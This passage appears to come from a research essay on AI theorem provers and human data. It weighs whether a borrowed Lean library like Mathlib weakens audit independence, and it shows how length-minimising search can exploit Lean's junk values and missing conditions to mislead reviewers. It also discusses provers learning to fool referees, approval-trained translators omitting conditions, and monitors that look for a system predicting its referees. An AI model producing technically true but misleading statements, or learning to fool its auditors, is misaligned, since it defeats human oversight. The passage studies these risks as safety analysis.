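None of these studies examines a learner that built its own library without any exposure to human data. Work on other kinds of system is at an early stage. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) looks for convergence among networks that predict the results of actions, an extension it describes as largely unexplored.

For mathematics, one could run several theorem provers from different axioms or primitives, have each generate its own problems and choose its own library by compression, and compare the libraries. If the libraries agreed with one another and with Mathlib, the subject matter would probably explain the agreement. If they agreed with one another but not with Mathlib, compression would lead to stable concepts that are not ours. If they all differed, the result would depend on the primitives, the problems and the search method.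 Barkeshli and colleagues do not assume that mathematics had to develop as it did. They compare its development to the history of life, in which natural law sets strong constraints but many features depend on chance.

Even if the system's concepts matched human ones perfectly, someone would have to replace its arbitrary labels with familiar names. This requires knowledge of human mathematics, but people could do it after the search finished, without giving the system any human data.

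## Whether a borrowed language weakens the case for avoiding human models

A theorem prover that measures length with Mathlib holds some information about people, even if nobody has trained it on their judgements. Whether this defeats the purpose of such a system depends on what makes human models dangerous. Kumar and Garrabrant gave four reasons for caution. A list of definitions hardly matters for three of them, but the remaining one, the independence of audits, needs closer examination.

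### Independent audits

Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people want from the procedures they use to judge whether they have got it, such as approving whatever looks good after a limited inspection. A human model captures these procedures. In their example, a system designs a mass transit network for a new city. Its operators test it on invented cities, and it returns reasonable-looking plans with arguments and metrics in their favour. If the system has learned what people approve of, the plans may look good for that reason alone, so their appearance is weaker evidence of their quality than it would be if the system hadn't learned this.

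An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose half of a system's plans are good, and inspectors approve 90% of the good plans and 20% of the bad ones. The probability that an approved plan is good is then 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or 82%. If the system has learned to make bad plans look good, so that inspectors approve 80% of them, the probability falls to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.40), or 53%, which is barely above the 50% for plans that haven't been inspected.

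Kumar and Garrabrant express the problem as mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. A human model raises the mutual information between a system's outputs and its auditors' judgement. For mathematics this measure seems too broad, because a competent referee will agree with a correct proof simply because it is correct. It is information about the referee's mistakes that weakens an audit. In a 2021 conversation with Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, Garrabrant said that he did not intend mutual information as the actual test and that the right concept may not exist yet.

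A library of definitions contains little of this harmful information, since it records people's concepts and background knowledge rather than their errors. The point at which human information enters also matters. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that whenever people reject a system's flawed output, debug the system and try again, they bias it towards fooling them. They worry more about a system that uses a human model during its search, where the pressure is stronger and acts more often. They compare such a system to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the material. A fixed library keeps this pressure outside the search, because its authors finished the definitions before the prover started, and the prover can't coin a name to persuade a referee. Some pressure would return if the designers revised the library each time referees rejected a proof.

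### Bugs, simulated minds and agents

Kumar and Garrabrant also consider what happens if designers make an ordinary programming mistake. They expect the worst outcomes to depend on what the system knows about people, and they describe three ways this could happen:

- The system could pursue wrongly encoded values. In their toy example, a mistake reverses the sign of the objective.
- It could manipulate people, which is easier with a good model of what they overlook.
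- Other actors could threaten the things people value in order to influence a system that cares about those values.

A prover with a reversed length criterion would write the longest proofs it could, which would be a nuisance but not a catastrophe. A library of definitions doesn't encode anyone's values, so it wouldn't show a system what to threaten, and it would help a manipulative system only slightly. Mathlib also includes explanations in English, which cautious designers would remove.

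Another concern is that a detailed model of people might have experiences that matter morally. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the improper treatment of such models "mind crime". Kumar and Garrabrant also warn that a system that has to predict purposeful reasoners may search through possible reasoners and end up running an unexpected agent with aims of its own, although they consider the added risk small.

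Neither concern seems to apply to definitions, which do not simulate or predict anyone. Both apply more plausibly to a large language model that serves as the code. A prover's search could produce a goal-directed component even without human data, but a borrowed library would not be the cause.

### Tasks that already point to people

No task is completely free of human information. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that a task that seems unrelated to people can still leak some information about the human purposes behind it. The specification of a transit network can hardly avoid information about people, because the network is for human passengers. An abstract puzzle leaks less, although the leak grows if someone has designed the puzzle to represent a practical human problem.

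A theorem prover receives some information about humans even without a library, because the list of theorems to prove reflects what interests mathematicians. This is hard to reconcile with another of Kumar and Garrabrant's remarks, that if human modelling is a bad idea, it is best not to do it at all. If every useful task carries a little human information, designers can choose only how much to allow and what kind. Shah proposed a scale from 0 to 10, with a system's position depending mainly on its task. A prover with Mathlib would probably be near the bottom.

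### Dividing by zero

An audit can fail even if the system has no information about its auditors. Mathematicians leave 1/0 undefined, but a function in Lean must return a value for every input of the right type. Lean returns 0 for 1/0, which its users call a junk value. According to *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean* (2025), division in earlier versions required a proof that the denominator was not zero, but this made formulas awkward to rewrite.

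| Statement | On paper | In Lean |
|---|---|---|
| For all a, b and c, (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c | True if c is not 0 | True, since both sides are 0 when c is 0 |
| For every n, n/n = 1 | True if n is not 0 | False, since 0/0 is 0 |
| There is an x for which 1/x = 0 | False | True, since x can be 0 |

The rule for adding fractions shows the appeal of the convention. Its author can drop the condition that the common denominator is not 0, and readers still get everything they expect. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2023), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard calls this the canonical example. In the same discussion, Sebastien Gouezel points out that Mathlib's formula for changing variables in an integral doesn't require the integral to exist, because both sides are 0 if it doesn't.

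The statement about 1/x is more dangerous. It has eight tokens in Lean's notation. Requiring x to be nonzero adds four tokens and makes the statement false, so no system could prove it. A search for short provable statements would therefore keep the eight-token version.

Readers are unlikely to misread such a simple case, but others are harder to spot. Lean gives a function the derivative 0 wherever it has no derivative. On paper, a function on the real line whose derivative is 0 everywhere is constant, but in Lean the same description also fits a curve too jagged to have a derivative anywhere.

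A hypothetical example shows how minimising length can select a misleading case. Suppose engineers ask for a test plan with a failure rate below 1%, defined as failures divided by trials. Lean defines 0/0 as 0, so a plan with no trials has a failure rate of 0 and meets the requirement. It is also the shortest possible plan, and a single calculation proves that it qualifies. A system that minimises length would therefore choose it, but an engineer who read only that the failure rate was below 1% would assume that the plan included some tests.

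The system can mislead engineers in this way without a model of them. The familiar vocabulary contributes to the mistake, though, because an engineer who met an unknown operation called "d17" would look up its definition but would see no reason to look up a division sign.

### How brevity rewards missing conditions

Junk values exist partly because people also like short proofs. Clason, Helin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* that junk values are convenient for people who write proofs by hand, because handling exceptional inputs properly makes the arguments longer. The researchers had AI agents write a Lean library, AutoIP, for part of the mathematics of inverse problems, which involve inferring causes from measurements.

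One of their lemmas concerns two subspaces, U and V, where U is finite-dimensional and has fewer dimensions than V. It should show that V contains a nonzero vector at right angles to all of U. The first Lean version measured dimensions with a function that returns 0 as a junk value for every infinite-dimensional space. If V is infinite-dimensional, the condition then requires the dimension of U to be less than 0, which is impossible, so the formal lemma doesn't cover that case. A reviewer has to know the junk value of every function in the statement to notice this.

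Clason and colleagues corrected the lemma and now try to define new functions only where they make sense. This makes the proofs longer, which they accept because machines write them. A strict length criterion would favor the opposite choice.

Omitted conditions can cause the same problem as junk values. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of math problems stated in Lean, notes that informal texts may exclude trivial cases without mentioning them, whereas a formal statement must exclude them explicitly. Each exclusion adds tokens. Suppose that one candidate statement in a hundred omits a condition the reader takes for granted, and that this makes it shorter than any candidate that includes the condition. A system that picks a candidate at random will mislead the reader 1% of the time. If it picks the shortest of 100 independent candidates, it will mislead the reader 1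 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, of the time.

These numbers are invented, but faulty statements are common enough that a search could find some. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems in 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks. They got 1,518 warnings about divisions whose denominators weren't guaranteed to be nonzero. That count overstates the problem, because the versions overlap and some warnings were false alarms. Of all 4,833 findings, the checks could certify only 398 as defects.

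They also describe a case in which a search did find such a fault. Aristotle, a prover developed by the company Harmonic, solved a problem posed by Paul Erdős by proving a weaker statement than he had intended. Nobody noticed the mistake until Aristotle found the trivial proof. Any search for proofs can exploit a missing condition, and a preference for short proofs would presumably make this more likely. But neither the audit nor AutoIP varied the pressure for brevity, so they can't establish how much more likely.

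The risk is smaller if people write the theorem and the system supplies only the proof. The system might still misuse familiar terms in its intermediate lemmas, and a reader could then misunderstand the argument even though the theorem is true as stated.

Designers could remove part of the incentive by leaving conditions out of the token count, or by requiring a proof that each denominator is nonzero. They could also screen statements for known traps. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) does this using a catalogue of Lean's junk values, and *Lean-GAP* (2026) lists eleven suspicious patterns, such as replacing a condition with the word "True". In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), Yury Kudryashov suggests building a library on top of Mathlib with meanings closer to those used on paper. These measures require a list of exceptional cases but no record of the mistakes people make.

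Clason and colleagues used a more general test. For each statement, a program had AI agents prove that some example meets the conditions and another doesn't. One textbook theorem passed at first because the agents used an operator that sends everything to zero, on a space with a single point. When the researchers demanded non-trivial examples, the agents still used the zero operator for this theorem alone. The theorem is true, but its condition can hold only in degenerate cases.

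The same test would have missed the faulty lemma about dimensions, because ordinary finite-dimensional spaces satisfy its conditions. AI reviewers can miss such faults too. *AI4SLT* (2026) reports that three wrong statements in a library for statistical learning theory survived several rounds of an AI system's own review before a person found counterexamples. At least for now, a good audit needs someone who knows what the statement was meant to express.

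### When human oversight is worth the information

Some human information may be worth having if it lets people supervise how a system reasons as well as what it produces. Garrabrant and Shah agreed that feedback on results can be fairly independent of people. A proof checker's verdict is an example. Feedback on reasoning probably carries much more human information, since people would have to draw on their own ways of thinking to give it. Shah guessed that it would multiply the human information by ten for physics, a number he admitted making up. For marketing it would add perhaps 1%, because the task is already about people.

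Without such feedback, a system has to discover through long trial and error how to reason, and it may reach correct answers by methods nobody understands. Garrabrant accepted that this is a serious risk. He considered it different in kind from the risks of human models and wanted researchers to work on both.

His main reason for avoiding human models had also changed since 2019. He thought that after perhaps 20 years of work, people might be able to tell whether a system was thinking about physics or about humans, but he saw no hope of telling whether a system thinking about humans was trying to help or manipulate them. He therefore thought it would be easier to forbid all thoughts about humans than to forbid only the manipulative ones.

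Shah was more optimistic about oversight. He thought a plan with very little human modelling was far less likely to succeed, and he would not have put resources into it. He also expected a system built this way to become more dangerous than a supervised one if its abilities grew without limit, because it could have reasons to learn about people on its own initiative.

They were not discussing libraries, but a library seems to offer some of the oversight Shah wanted while giving the system little information about people. Its terms let people follow the intermediate steps of a proof, and nobody has to grade those steps. It complicates Garrabrant's simple rule, since a monitor that looks for any trace of people would always find Mathlib. But the designers know what they put in, so the monitor could look for information about people that the library doesn't contain. A clear warning sign would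 be a prover starting to predict how its referees would react.

### Four designs compared

The table compares four ways of getting readable proofs. The ratings are a judgement based on the evidence above and do not come from any of these authors.

| Design | What it reveals about people | Likely readability | How well an audit holds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed human library | Their concepts and background knowledge, but little about their errors | Good for readers who know the library | Fairly well, if someone checks for missing conditions |
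| Library learned by compression | Little, unless people supplied the proofs it compresses | Uncertain, since readers may have to learn new concepts | Fairly well, but referees may misunderstand a concept that is close to a familiar one |
| Minimal formal language with a separate translator | Little in the prover, a great deal in the translator | Very poor before translation, possibly excellent after it | Well for the formal statement, poorly for the prose |
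| Openly declared reader model | Anything from a few bits to detailed habits of reasoning | Good if the model resembles the actual readers | Worse the more realistic the model is |

A fixed human library seems the best starting point, because people can inspect all of it before the search begins. A learned library contains less human information, and its unfamiliar names at least encourage referees to look up definitions. But there is too little evidence that referees would then understand the concepts.

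A separate translator keeps human information out of the prover, but translation can introduce errors. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a prose proof that factorised x³ − x² − x + 1 incorrectly. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot returned a correct proof with the right factors. Lean accepted this proof, but that did not verify the original argument. They also found more technical mismatches between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean version. One estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and is therefore weaker. They do not claim that the paper's proof is wrong.

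In the design considered here, the translator would work in the other direction, from Lean to prose. This should be easier, because the formal text is unambiguous. People have already done it with proofs by Aristotle. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) is a readable account of one of them. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a gap in a proof drafted by ChatGPT that was discovered only after Aristotle had produced a complete formal version. Translating the Lean proof back into ordinary language revealed that Aristotle had repaired the gap. In both cases, Aristotle started from an informal argument written by a language model, so neither shows how hard it would be to translate proofs from a prover that had never had such help.

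An automatic translator would need a detailed human model to write good prose. If its designers trained it on readers' approval, it could learn to leave out awkward conditions, and Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about audits would apply to it in full. Readers could guard against this by comparing the prose statement with the formal one, as reviewers of AutoIP do without having to read the proofs. That comparison would not check the translator's explanation of why the theorem is true.

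The prover in this design would also need definitions of its own. Writing the number 1 in Bourbaki's formal language takes trillions of symbols without definitions, so a truly minimal language is impractical for advanced mathematics. The translator would probably receive proofs that use a library of definitions learned by compression, and would have to explain the library's concepts as well as the proofs.

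An openly declared reader model lets auditors know what the system is optimising for. But a realistic model includes how people reason, and the system uses it throughout its search. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to avoid this situation. Auditors could partly compensate by testing the proofs on different readers, with questions that played no part in the declared model.
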